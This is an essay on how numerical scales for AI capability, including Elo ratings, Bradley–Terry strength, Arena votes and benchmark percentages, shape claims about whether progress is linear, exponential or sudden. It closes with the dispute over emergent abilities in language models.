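# Putting numbers on AI systems' intelligence when only their ranking is agreed

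## What a ranking leaves open

Researchers, companies and governments describe progress in artificial intelligence with numbers such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, ratings from head-to-head contests, indices that combine many tests, and the length of task a system can finish. These numbers rank AI systems. They also imply how far apart the systems are, and people rely on those distances when they call progress steady, exponential or explosive. But two people can agree on the ranking of every AI system and still disagree about how much better the newest one is.

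Suppose a laboratory releases one system a year for four years, and everyone agrees that each is more intelligent than the one before. On some scale A, the systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8. Simple formulas convert A into three more scales.

| Scale | First system | Second | Third | Fourth | Yearly gains | Shape of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1, 2, 4 | exponential |
| log₂ A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | linear |
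| A/(1+A) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.17, 0.13, 0.09 | slowing |
| 2 to the power A | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 2, 12, 240 | explosive (faster than exponential) |

The systems and their ranking are the same in every row. The formulas are plausible. For example, if A is the odds that a system solves a certain kind of problem, then A/(1+A) is the probability that it does, so odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

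The choice of row affects forecasts. A forecaster who expects next year's gain to equal last year's would give the fifth system a score of 8 + 4 = 12 on scale A. The same rule gives 4 on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to 16 on A. It gives 0.98 on A/(1+A), which corresponds to 44, and 496 on the last scale, which corresponds to about 9. The same rule and history therefore produce forecasts from about 9 to 44 on A. The highest comes from A/(1+A), the scale on which progress looks slowest, because near its ceiling of 1 a small gain requires a large increase in A.

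A rule-maker would face the same difficulty. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a paper on AI systems that help build their own successors, lists "speed limits on capability increase per month" among the restrictions a government or company might adopt. A limit of one unit a year on log₂ A would let the laboratory release all four systems. The same limit on A would stop it at the third. The same limit on A/(1+A) could never bind, because that scale runs only from zero to one.

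### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, and ended in disagreement, largely over what "measure" meant. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case, proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule counts as measurement, and that the useful question is which kind it is. The kind depends on how much the numbers can be changed while still representing the same facts, and a scale that allows fewer changes gives more information.

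The lowest type in his classification is numbers that serve only as names, like those on footballers' shirts. The three types above it matter for AI.

The numbers on an *ordinal scale* show only the order of the things measured. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, which are ranked by which scratches which. Any change to the numbers that keeps their order, called a *monotone transformation*, is permissible, however much it stretches or compresses the gaps between them. The four rows of the table above are monotone transformations of one another.

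On an *interval scale*, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. This leaves only the *affine transformations*, B = aA + b with a positive, as permissible changes. They move the zero and resize the unit but preserve the relative size of gaps. For example, multiplying a Celsius temperature by 1.8 and adding 32 converts it to Fahrenheit.

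A *ratio scale*, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. The only permissible change is to multiply every value by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. Interval and ratio scales are both *cardinal*, meaning that the sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful.

For Stevens, a scale's type depends on which empirical operations are available. An ordinal scale needs a way to establish which of two things is greater. An interval scale also needs a way to establish that two differences are equal, which early thermometers did by treating equal expansions of a fluid as equal differences in temperature. A ratio scale needs a way to establish that two ratios are equal. A ranking of AI systems establishes only which of two systems is more intelligent, not whether two differences or ratios in intelligence are equal. Stevens described the scales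 of human intelligence tests as also ordinal, though they "try to approximate interval scales", and he saw no need to define zero intelligence.

The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his scheme as a guide to data analysis, particularly in the design of statistical software. Their objection concerns which statistics an analyst may compute, and it doesn't change the arithmetic of the four rows.

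Suppes and Zinnes (1963) point out in *Basic Measurement Theory* that you cannot tell a scale's type from its numbers alone. The list 1, 2, 4, 8 could be four lengths in metres or four arbitrary labels in the right order. Its type depends on which other lists would have represented the same facts equally well. From this they derive the test that a numerical statement is meaningful only if no permissible relabelling changes whether it is true.

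They try the test on temperature. If today's maximum is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius the same maxima are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15, so "10% hotter" depends on the scale as well as the weather. Ratios of *differences* are the same on both scales. With maxima of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit on successive days, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, whether measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

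The same test sorts the things people commonly say about AI progress.

| Claim | Weakest scale on which it has a meaning | The four systems |
|---|---|---|
| "X is better than Y" | ordinal | same answer on all four scales |
| "This jump was bigger than the last" | one that ranks the gaps, between ordinal and interval | last jump the biggest on A, the smallest on A/(1+A) |
| "Progress is accelerating" | ranked gaps if the dates are evenly spaced, otherwise interval | yes on A, no on log₂ A |
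| "This jump was twice the last" | interval | true on A only |
| "Laboratory X's systems are better on average" | interval | depends on the scale |
| "Twice as capable" | ratio | second against first: true on A and on 2 to the power A |
| "Capability grows 50% a year" | ratio | constant growth (100%) on A only |

The second line needs a scale type that isn't on Stevens's list. Suppes and Zinnes call it *hyperordinal*. Such a scale fixes which gaps are larger than others, but not by how much. Their example is 1, 2, 4, 8, which can be relabeled as 1, 2, 5, 15. Every gap that was larger than another is still larger, though the last gap has gone from twice the previous one to more than three times it. Someone who could reliably judge only which of two advances in AI was bigger would have a scale of this kind. It would be enough to show that progress accelerated between evenly spaced releases,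 but not to calculate a growth rate.

A ranking does not determine which of two groups of systems has the higher average. Suppose one company owns the first and fourth systems, and another owns the second and third. A, log₂ A and A/(1+A) all rank the four systems in the same order, but the first company leads on A, with an average of 4.5 against 3, ties on log₂ A at 1.5, and trails on A/(1+A), 0.69 to 0.73.

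The claims at the bottom of the table need the strongest assumptions, and even an interval scale does not support them. An interval scale allows us to add 10 to every score on A, just as we add a constant to convert Celsius to kelvin. The systems then score 11, 12, 14 and 18, and the constant growth of 100% a year becomes growth of 9%, then 17%, then 29%. Anyone who says that AI capability "grows by so many per cent a year" is therefore assuming a true zero of capability as well as a spacing between systems.

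### What relabelling does to growth

The effect on growth follows from two lines of calculus. Let A(t) be the level of the best system at time t, and let B = φ(A) be a relabelling of it, where φ is any smooth function that always rises. The speed of progress on the new scale is

dB/dt = φ′(A) · dA/dt

and the acceleration is

d²B/dt² = φ′(A) · d²A/dt² + φ″(A) · (dA/dt)².

The factor φ′(A) is the local stretch, the number of units of B that correspond to one small unit of A at that level. It is positive, so a rise on one scale is a rise on the other. The second line has an extra term containing φ″(A), which measures how the stretch changes as the level rises. If the stretch shrinks at higher levels, φ″ is negative, and a large enough negative term can outweigh a positive acceleration on the old scale and make the acceleration on the new scale negative. The sign of the acceleration is sure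 to stay the same for every possible history only if φ″ is zero everywhere, which means φ is affine. This is why the table of claims lists an interval scale as the requirement for acceleration.

If A doubles every year, the two terms cancel under the logarithm. A's acceleration is positive and growing, but the logarithm stretches A less and less as A rises, which subtracts exactly as much and leaves a straight line. Under A/(1+A), the same steady doubling gives an acceleration that is positive while A is below 1, zero at 1 and negative above it. The four systems began at 1, so they appeared to slow down from the start. Had the laboratory begun at one eighth and doubled at the same rate until it reached 1, the scores would have been 0.11, 0.20, 0.33 and 0.50, with gains that grow each year.

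In a more extreme example from Ord, a level that rises as the tenth power of time accelerates steeply, but its logarithm equals ten times the logarithm of time and so rises ever more slowly.

He also applies the relabelling to equations that model AI systems improving AI. These models usually make the speed of progress depend on the level already reached, so that dA/dt = f(A). In the simplest one, dA/dt = kA, a system twice as capable advances the field twice as fast. Now let B be the natural logarithm of A. The equation becomes dB/dt = k, in which the speed of progress no longer depends on the level. Smarter systems therefore speed up research when progress is measured on A but not when it is measured on B, even though both equations describe the same events in the same years. So whether intelligence brings increasing or diminishing returns to further progress depends on the scale as much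 as the shape of a chart does, although growth to infinity by a finite date depends less on the scale.

A relabelling φ can turn a single rising history A(t) into any other rising curve g(t). Because A never stops rising, it passes each level on exactly one date, so φ can send each level of A to the height of g on that date. Both curves rise over time, so φ preserves order, and the relabelled history B(t) is identical to g(t). The construction is even easier with a finite list of releases. Any four increasing numbers preserve the ranking of four systems, so scores of 0, 1, 2 and 100 could show two years of slow progress and then a leap without contradicting it.

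Relabelling cannot turn a rise into a fall or change the date on which a system appeared. The same relabelling must also apply to every laboratory's history. If a rival laboratory's systems score 1, 3, 5 and 7 on A in the same four years, the rival starts level with the first laboratory, leads in the second and third years, and falls behind in the fourth. No order-preserving scale can then make both laboratories' progress steady, because two straight lines that start at the same point and separate never meet again. A ranking of many systems, with dates, therefore excludes some combinations of shapes, even though it excludes none for a single laboratory.

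### What intelligence is, who has more, and how much more

Arguments about measuring AI often treat three questions as one: what intelligence is, whether all systems can be put in a single order by it, and how far apart the systems in that order are. Mineral hardness shows that answering the first two may not answer the third. Mineralogists know what they mean by resistance to scratching, and the scratch test ranks their samples, but the resulting numbers don't show whether the step from one mineral to the next is large or small. AI researchers could likewise define intelligence perfectly and rank every system correctly without learning how far apart the systems are.

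Ord treats the first two questions as a single problem, the lack of a generally agreed conception of intelligence to measure, which he says is widely recognised. His second problem, which he calls "much less widely recognised", is the spacing. Even if we had a linear ordering of all AI systems, he writes, it would be very unclear how to assign numbers to them, and there may be no fact of the matter about which measure is more natural. He is surely right that this problem is neglected. Anyone who has followed AI knows about the disputes over definitions, but people share growth curves with hardly any explanation of why the vertical axis is spaced as it is.

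Suppes and Zinnes make the same separation in measurement theory, between justifying an assignment of numbers and determining how far that assignment is unique. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies this framework to AI. It defines a measurement as a mapping from the set of AI systems, ordered by "is at least as capable as", to the real numbers, ordered by "greater than or equal to". If the mapping has to preserve only that order, the numbers are ordinal, and any order-preserving transformation of them is equally good. Perrier adds that the quantitative tools of reliability engineering and risk analysis need variables of known scale type, so engineers cannot simply feed capability scores into them and trust the result.

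Even the ranking is open to dispute, because AI systems have many skills and one system may lead in some and trail in others. If P scores 90 in programming and 50 in writing, while Q scores 60 and 75, then P wins 70 to 67.5 with equal weights. If writing gets 60% of the weight, Q wins 69 to 66. The order holds for all weights only when one system is at least as good as the other at every skill. A weighted average also depends on the spacing of scores within each skill. Taking ten times the square root of each programming score keeps their order, but Q then wins 76 to 72 with equal weights.

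People also disagree about what the average should include. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires capabilities, so the training data and computing power it used count against it. On that view, a system could score highest on every test and still rank below one that used less data and computing power.

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, raise more practical doubts. They distinguish scoring a system from measuring it, and describe leaderboards as "scores without scales". If GPT-4 answers 86% of the questions correctly in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and Claude answers 84%, they argue that it does not immediately follow that GPT-4 is more capable. The test may draw on several abilities that no single number can summarise. The two-point gap may be noise, or other questions from the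 same subjects might have reversed the order. These are strong reasons to be careful when scores are close, but they matter much less when one system beats another by a wide margin on nearly everything, as newer systems generally do against those several years older.

From here on, we assume that everyone accepts a single ranking of all the systems being compared. This is a strong assumption for intelligence in general, but a weak one for a single skill with a clear way to decide which system is better. Even then, the ranking doesn't show how far apart the systems are.

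## Chess engines: linear in Elo, exponential in odds

People who accept the same chess ratings disagree about whether chess programs, known as engines, have improved linearly or exponentially. Yet if numbers can establish how far apart two AI systems are, chess ratings should be among the best candidates. Chess is a single skill, and people agree that players should decide who is better by playing each other. The results also show how often one player beats another, which a ranking alone does not.

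### From odds to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, assigns each player a positive number called a *strength*, written s. The odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths:

odds of A beating B = s_A / s_B

If A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1, then A is a 2-to-1 favourite against B, B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, and A is a 6-to-1 favourite against C. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is the logarithm of strength with a unit and a zero chosen for convenience:

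R = 400 · log₁₀(s) + constant

When we subtract one rating from another, the constant disappears and the ratio of strengths becomes a difference in ratings:

R_A − R_B = 400 · log₁₀(s_A / s_B)

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 200 means about 3.2 to 1, or an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 100 means about 1.8 to 1, or 64%. Under this model, strength is measured on a ratio scale and Elo on an interval scale.

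If an engine gains 50 points a year, its odds against any fixed opponent grow by a factor of 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, each year. Over 30 years, it gains 1,500 points and its odds grow by a factor of about 5,600. The table shows such an engine against a fixed opponent who starts 750 points ahead.

| Year | Rating compared with the opponent | Odds against the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
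| 0 | −750 | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| 6 | −450 | 0.075 | 7.0% |
| 12 | −150 | 0.42 | 29.7% |
| 18 | +150 | 2.4 | 70.3% |
| 24 | +450 | 13 | 93.0% |
| 30 | +750 | 75 | 98.7% |

The rating rises linearly while the odds rise exponentially. The expected score rises faster and faster until the engine is as strong as its opponent, then more and more slowly as it approaches 100%. This pattern depends on the opponent. Against a much weaker player, the score's growth would have been slowing for all 30 years, and against a much stronger one, it would still be speeding up.

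### The argument over "only linear" progress

In a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question the idea of an intelligence explosion. His graph showed the best engines' Elo ratings rising almost linearly for more than 30 years, even though computing power and algorithm performance had both grown exponentially. If designing AI systems is like playing chess, he argued, exponentially better designers would produce only linearly better designs. In his simplest model, the speed of progress is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence grows with time T as T log T, which is barely faster than linear. The philosopher David Thorstad has also used chess data to argue against an intelligence explosion.

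Readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten replied in a further Princeton CITP post, *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He invented a rating called ExpElo, the exponential of Elo, which predicts results from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. He agreed that the two systems make the same predictions but maintained that Elo is the more natural measure of chess skill. Chess officials adopted Elo long before this debate about AI, and the U.S. Chess Federation divides players into classes (master, expert, A, B, C and so on) that are each 200 points wide.

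These are weak reasons. The classes are evenly spaced in Elo because the federation drew their boundaries on the Elo scale. The classes show that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but not that the steps from class B to class A and from expert to master are equal in any other sense.

Ord describes Bradley–Terry strength as the "more fundamental measure" and Elo as merely its logarithm, so papers that report only linear improvement in chess AI could equally have reported exponential improvement. But he says it is unclear which description is better.

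A better argument for Elo than Felten's comes from the quality of players' moves. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, proposed judging players by their moves instead of their results, using a strong engine to evaluate the alternatives in each position. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, compared the average error per move with the Elo ratings of human players. The error was 0.057 for players rated 2700 and 0.088 for players rated 2200, and it rose by roughly similar amounts with each 100-point drop in between. So if we measure skill by average error per move, equal steps in Elo are approximately equal steps in skill.

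This evidence comes from outside the rating system, but it depends on how we measure a mistake. Engines score positions in pawns, and Regan shrinks the differences when one side is already well ahead, because humans choose less carefully between moves in those positions. That is a reasonable way to model human play, but using the raw loss in pawns, or the logarithm of the error, could give a different spacing.

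The choice of scale also changes what Felten's example implies about returns to computing power. He puts the doubling time of computing power at 18 months, so at 50 Elo points a year, each doubling comes with 75 points, which multiplies the odds by about 1.54. Output therefore grows with the logarithm of computing power on the Elo scale, and as computing power to the power 0.62 on the strength scale. Returns diminish on both scales, but much less on the strength scale. If we replace the logarithm in Felten's model of machine design with that power, intelligence grows roughly as time to the power 2.6, which is much faster than linear growth but still not an explosion. This calculation attributes all the improvement to hardware. If better algorithms contributed as much as faster computers, the power would fall to about 0.31 and growth would slow to roughly time to the power 1.5.

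One of Felten's readers, Sami Liedes, argued that both scales are arbitrary because all we have is a ranking. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess", but gave image recognition as a task with a clear natural measure, the error rate. He conceded too much, because chess results give us more than a ranking. We can also learn from them that A scores 64% against B and 90% against C. But they don't determine whether we should treat equal odds ratios as equal steps, as Elo does, or treat the odds themselves as the amount of skill.

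### The rating of perfect play

Felten expected the argument to become moot because engines were approaching perfect play, which no player can surpass. Suppose, he wrote, that a player makes a non-optimal move 1% of the time and a game lasts 50 moves, so she errs about once every two games. Against a perfect opponent, she scores 50% in the half of the games where she makes no mistake. She therefore scores at least 25% overall, and the perfect player can be rated at most about 200 points above her. Such a ceiling appears on both scales, because if Elo stops rising, so does its exponential.

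For the height of the ceiling Felten relied on the chess researcher Ken Regan, who had estimated it at about 3600. In the 2012 compendium Regan fitted a straight line to the errors of human players:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

Extending the line that relates errors to rating gives 3571 for a player who makes no errors. Regan supported this by arguing that if a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, he scores 1%, so that opponent can be at most about 800 points stronger. That would limit a perfect player's rating to about 3600. But the line was fitted to players rated between 2200 and 2700, so the estimate goes nearly 900 points beyond the data.

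In late 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading engine Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan kept his estimate at 3500 to 3600, assuming that a slightly randomised version of the best engines could score at least 10 to 15% against any strategy. Felten, who put AlphaZero at about 3500, predicted that ratings would level off within a few years.

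Engine ratings have since passed 3600 on several lists. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test engines against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its blitz list in May. This doesn't refute Regan, because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary and each list sets its own. In 2017 CCRL rated Stockfish above 3400, while the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose scale Regan considered closer to human ratings, rated it at 3226. Subtracting that difference of at least 170 points from the 2026 figure puts Stockfish at about 3620 or a little lower, but only roughly, since the difference between the lists may have changed.

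A comparison within one list avoids the problem. On CCRL's blitz list, Houdini 6, one of the top engines of 2017, is rated 3520 on four processors. Stockfish 17.1, from 2025, is rated 272 points higher on eight. That is about 35 points a year, some of it from the extra processors. So progress slowed, but it didn't stop when Felten expected. It may be stopping now. In February, Stockfish 17 was rated 3800 and its successor 3803 on a hobbyist's list, SCCT (2026), each with a margin of error of 5 points.

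Regan has also become less certain. His seminar notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), give a range of 3500 to 4000 for perfect play. He thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17, with a little randomness added, could score 25% against any opponent, which would put the ceiling in the 3800s at most. His newer data on move quality no longer yield a single estimate, since one straight-line fit puts error-free play at 3193 and another puts perfect agreement with the engine's preferred moves above 5000. He warns that these data lose resolution above about 3100. The chess journalist Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit at about 4000 because he believes perfect play leads to a draw. That is a good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't determine where the limit is.

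### Is strength a true ratio scale?

Strength is easier to justify as a ratio scale than almost any other measure of AI ability. It has a true zero, the strength of a player who never scores. Anyone can estimate the ratio of two players' strengths by having them play enough games. The model can also be tested, because it implies that if A is a 2-to-1 favourite against B and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite against C. In a game, winning is nearly the same as being good, so we don't have to ask whether the score reflects the skill we care about.

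Draws are the most serious practical difficulty. The Bradley–Terry model allows only wins and losses, so chess ratings count each draw as half a win. AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws count as a score of 64 out of 100, which gives odds of 1.8 to 1 and a lead of 100 Elo points. If we count only the decisive games, the score is 28 to 0 and the estimated odds are infinite. The leading engines on CCRL's list draw between 75% and 90% of their games. At a draw rate of 85%, an engine that never loses is only about 53 Elo points ahead of its opponent, however much better its analysis is. Some testers prefer to discard draws, and a contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* argues that this prevents rating gains from shrinking when engines have more time to calculate.

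The same difficulty makes it hard to compare games. *Truth From Zero?* points out that the best Go and shogi programs of 2017 were more than 1,500 points above the best humans, while AlphaZero was less than 700 points above them in chess. Taken literally, those gaps are odds of more than 5,600 to 1 and less than 56 to 1. Regan attributes the difference to the frequency of draws in chess. We can't infer that the programs understood Go a hundred times better than chess.

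Luck has a similar effect. If a coin toss decided half of all chess games, the best possible player would score 75% against the worst, a gap of 191 Elo points, even though nobody's skill had changed.

Ratios of strength also depend on what counts as one contest. Suppose there are no draws and the first player to win two games wins the match. A player with 2-to-1 odds of winning each game has odds of about 2.9 to 1 of winning the match. If the player improves to 4-to-1 odds in each game, the match odds rise to about 8.6 to 1. The player has become twice as strong measured by games, but about three times as strong measured by matches. Both figures are correct, and the results don't show which one measures the player's skill.

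The model also assumes that results are transitive. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, no set of strengths reproduces the results, and the model's best fit rates all three players equal. A milder form of this problem affects the idea of a highest possible rating. Peter Gerdes, commenting on *Truth From Zero?*, pointed out that the highest rating would go to a player who not only avoids mistakes but also steers opponents into positions they misplay. That player's rating would depend on whom it plays. In Go, researchers have trained programs that reliably beat one of the strongest engines by exploiting its blind spots, even though amateurs can beat those programs.

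The engine lists show the same dependence. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports ratings for two variants of chess that shuffle the starting positions of the pieces. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on the first list and 3829 on the second. The lists differ in more than their zero, because some gaps between engines also change. Halogen 16 is 198 points behind Stockfish on the first list and 121 behind on the second, although the gap between Stockfish and Dragon 3.3 is 95 points on both.

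The exponential growth in odds depends on the logistic curve used in the formula above. Elo's original system instead assumed that each player's performance varies from game to game according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points. The two assumptions give nearly the same odds for players of similar ability, but the odds diverge as the gap in ability widens.

| Rating gap | Odds on the logistic curve | Odds on the normal curve |
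|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | about 430 to 1 |
| 1,500 | 5,600 to 1 | about 18 million to 1 |

Testers can't easily measure the odds across a 1,500-point gap directly, because an engine from 30 years ago might not score once in thousands of games against a modern one. They infer the gap from chains of matches between closer engines, and the curve used to convert scores into rating differences determines how those matches add up. On the normal curve, a steady gain of 50 points a year makes the odds grow faster than exponentially. The game results alone therefore don't establish exponential progress, even when progress is measured in odds. The factor of 1.33 a year is well supported between engines of similar strength, but the factor of 5,600 over 30 years is an extrapolation.

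### Ratings of language models

Language models don't normally play against each other, but people can compare their answers. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports the ratings on a scale like Elo's. A lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated model is expected to get about 64% of the votes, counting a tie as half a vote for each model.

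The size of a lead depends heavily on what people ask. Suppose two models each win half of the easy requests, but one gives the better answer to every hard request. If 20% of requests are hard, the better model wins 60% of the votes and leads by about 70 points. If half are hard, the same two models are about 190 points apart, because the better one wins 75% of the votes. Easy requests pull the two ratings together, as draws do in chess, and more requests become easy as models improve.

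Odds also measure how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. A model whose replies are slightly clearer every time could win ten votes out of eleven and lead by 400 points. Another model might solve problems that its rival can't, but lead by much less because those problems seldom come up. Voters also respond to an answer's length and formatting, and may miss mistakes in subjects they don't know well.

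When one model has ten times the winning odds of another, we know how people would vote if they compared the two on the usual mix of requests. This doesn't show that the model is ten times as intelligent, or that a 100-point gain this year was as large an advance in intelligence as a 100-point gain two years ago. In chess, the odds of winning at least measure success at the task itself, because a player's aim is to win. A vote on Arena is only evidence about the quality of an answer, which is only one sign of intelligence.

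## Benchmark percentages and the dispute over sudden abilities

Most tests of AI systems involve no opponent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a system's score is usually the percentage it completes. This percentage measures tasks solved on a ratio scale. Zero means the system solved nothing, and a system that solves 60 tasks out of 100 has solved twice as many as one that solves 30. But people usually want to know how skilled a system is, and the percentage can at best rank systems by skill.

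### How the choice of tasks sets the spacing

Suppose a system solves every task up to its skill level and none above it. Its score is then the share of tasks at or below that level. A more skilled system never scores lower, but the difference between two systems' scores depends on how many tasks the designer put between their levels. The table shows the scores of five such systems on three benchmarks of 100 tasks each. The systems are released a year apart, and each is one level above the last.

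| Benchmark | Tasks at levels 1 to 5 | Scores of the five systems | Shape of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy tasks | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 40, 70, 85, 95, 100 | slowing |
| Mostly hard tasks | 5, 10, 15, 30, 40 | 5, 15, 30, 60, 100 | accelerating |
| Mostly middling tasks | 5, 10, 70, 10, 5 | 5, 15, 85, 95, 100 | one sudden jump |

The number of tasks at each level corresponds to φ′, the local stretch, in the calculus of relabelling. Designers set it, often unintentionally, when they decide which tasks to include. Putting 20 tasks at every level would still be a choice of stretch, because the levels are only ranked, and nobody has established that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5.

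At the ends of the scale, percentages don't even preserve the ranking. Every system too weak for the easiest task scores zero, and every system that can do the hardest scores 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%, the score from random guessing. A system that can solve a third of the questions and guesses the rest scores 50%, and one that can solve two thirds scores 75%. The second can solve twice as many questions, but its score is only one and a half times as high. Errors in the answer key can also lower the ceiling. If the key is wrong for five questions in a hundred, a perfect system scores about 95%.

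FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, originally had about 300 problems in its main set. A system that solves half of them isn't halfway to automating mathematics. If the next system scores 20 percentage points higher, it has solved about 60 more problems. That could reflect a broad improvement or a single technique that solves 60 similar problems, and we would have to look at the problems to find out. Even the ranking is uncertain when one system solves more of the main set and another solves more of the hardest problems.

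Some critics of benchmark charts therefore accept such scores for ranking systems loosely and for recording milestones, such as the first time a system solves a certain kind of problem. They reject claims that progress is slowing or has just jumped, that AI is "more than halfway" to superhuman skill, or that a trend line shows when it will get there. They are right about the first two, but only partly right about trend lines. A forecast that a system will score 80% by December is about tasks, and anyone can check it then without measuring skill. It becomes unreliable when the forecaster treats 80% as a distance travelled towards some level of intelligence. Even a forecast about scores alone needs evidence that scores on the benchmark follow a particular curve, because extrapolating the same past scores on different scales gives different predictions.

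### Accuracy or error?

Whether progress in image recognition appears to be slowing can depend on how it is measured. In 2017 a writer who tracked machine learning benchmarks judged that progress was slowing, because the gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking. She later became convinced that the negative logarithm of the error rate was a better measure, and redrew the charts. Progress on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, now looked linear. Results on five of six other image collections clearly rose over time, some of them linearly.

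A system that halves its error rate each year produces both pictures.

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | −log₂ of error rate | Images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 2.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 4.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 5.3 | 40 |

Gains in accuracy slow, the logarithm rises steadily, and the number of images per mistake, which resembles an engineer's mean time between failures, doubles every year. She abandoned accuracy because any score with a maximum of 100% must flatten as it approaches that limit, however quickly the errors disappear. That is a good reason to distrust a flattening curve, but it doesn't justify choosing the logarithm over images per mistake, which shows the same progress as exponential.

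Felten considered the error rate itself the natural measure here. But people who agree on this measure can still disagree about whether a fall from 20% to 10% is a bigger advance than a fall from 5% to 2.5%. The first fall removes four times as many mistakes, but both halve the error rate.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The best-known dispute over benchmark scores is about whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On their charts, models perform no better than chance up to a certain size, and larger models perform well above chance. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

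Their evidence came from existing tests of five families of language models. They compared models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training and the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). The scores of Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

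These results impressed people but also worried them, because a dangerous ability might appear without warning too. In their survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) count 137 emergent abilities in the 2022 paper's list.

How sudden a jump looks depends partly on the horizontal axis. The survey reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Charts of emergence usually have a logarithmic axis, which gives each tenfold increase in size the same width. On such a chart, progress speeds up, from about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase between the first two models to 64 between the last two. If the axis instead gives each additional billion parameters the same width, progress slows down, from 1 point per billion to 0.44.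 The logarithmic axis is a choice, though researchers have good reasons to prefer it, since laboratories scale their models by multiples.

In the reply that attracted the most attention, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that researchers create the jump by their choice of measure for the vertical axis. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. A test that demands an exact answer gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens right with probability p to the power L. The same arithmetic applies to any chain of steps that must all succeed.

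| Accuracy on each step | All of 10 steps right | All of 30 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% |

If a model's accuracy on each step rose from 0.50 to 0.80, someone who looked only at 30-step tasks would see almost no change. A later rise from 0.90 to 0.99 would look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. For ten-step tasks, the score is φ(p) = p¹⁰, where p is the accuracy per step, and the local stretch is 10p⁹. One extra percentage point of accuracy per step adds about 0.02 points to the ten-step score when p is 0.50 and about 6.3 points when p is 0.95, over 300 times as much.

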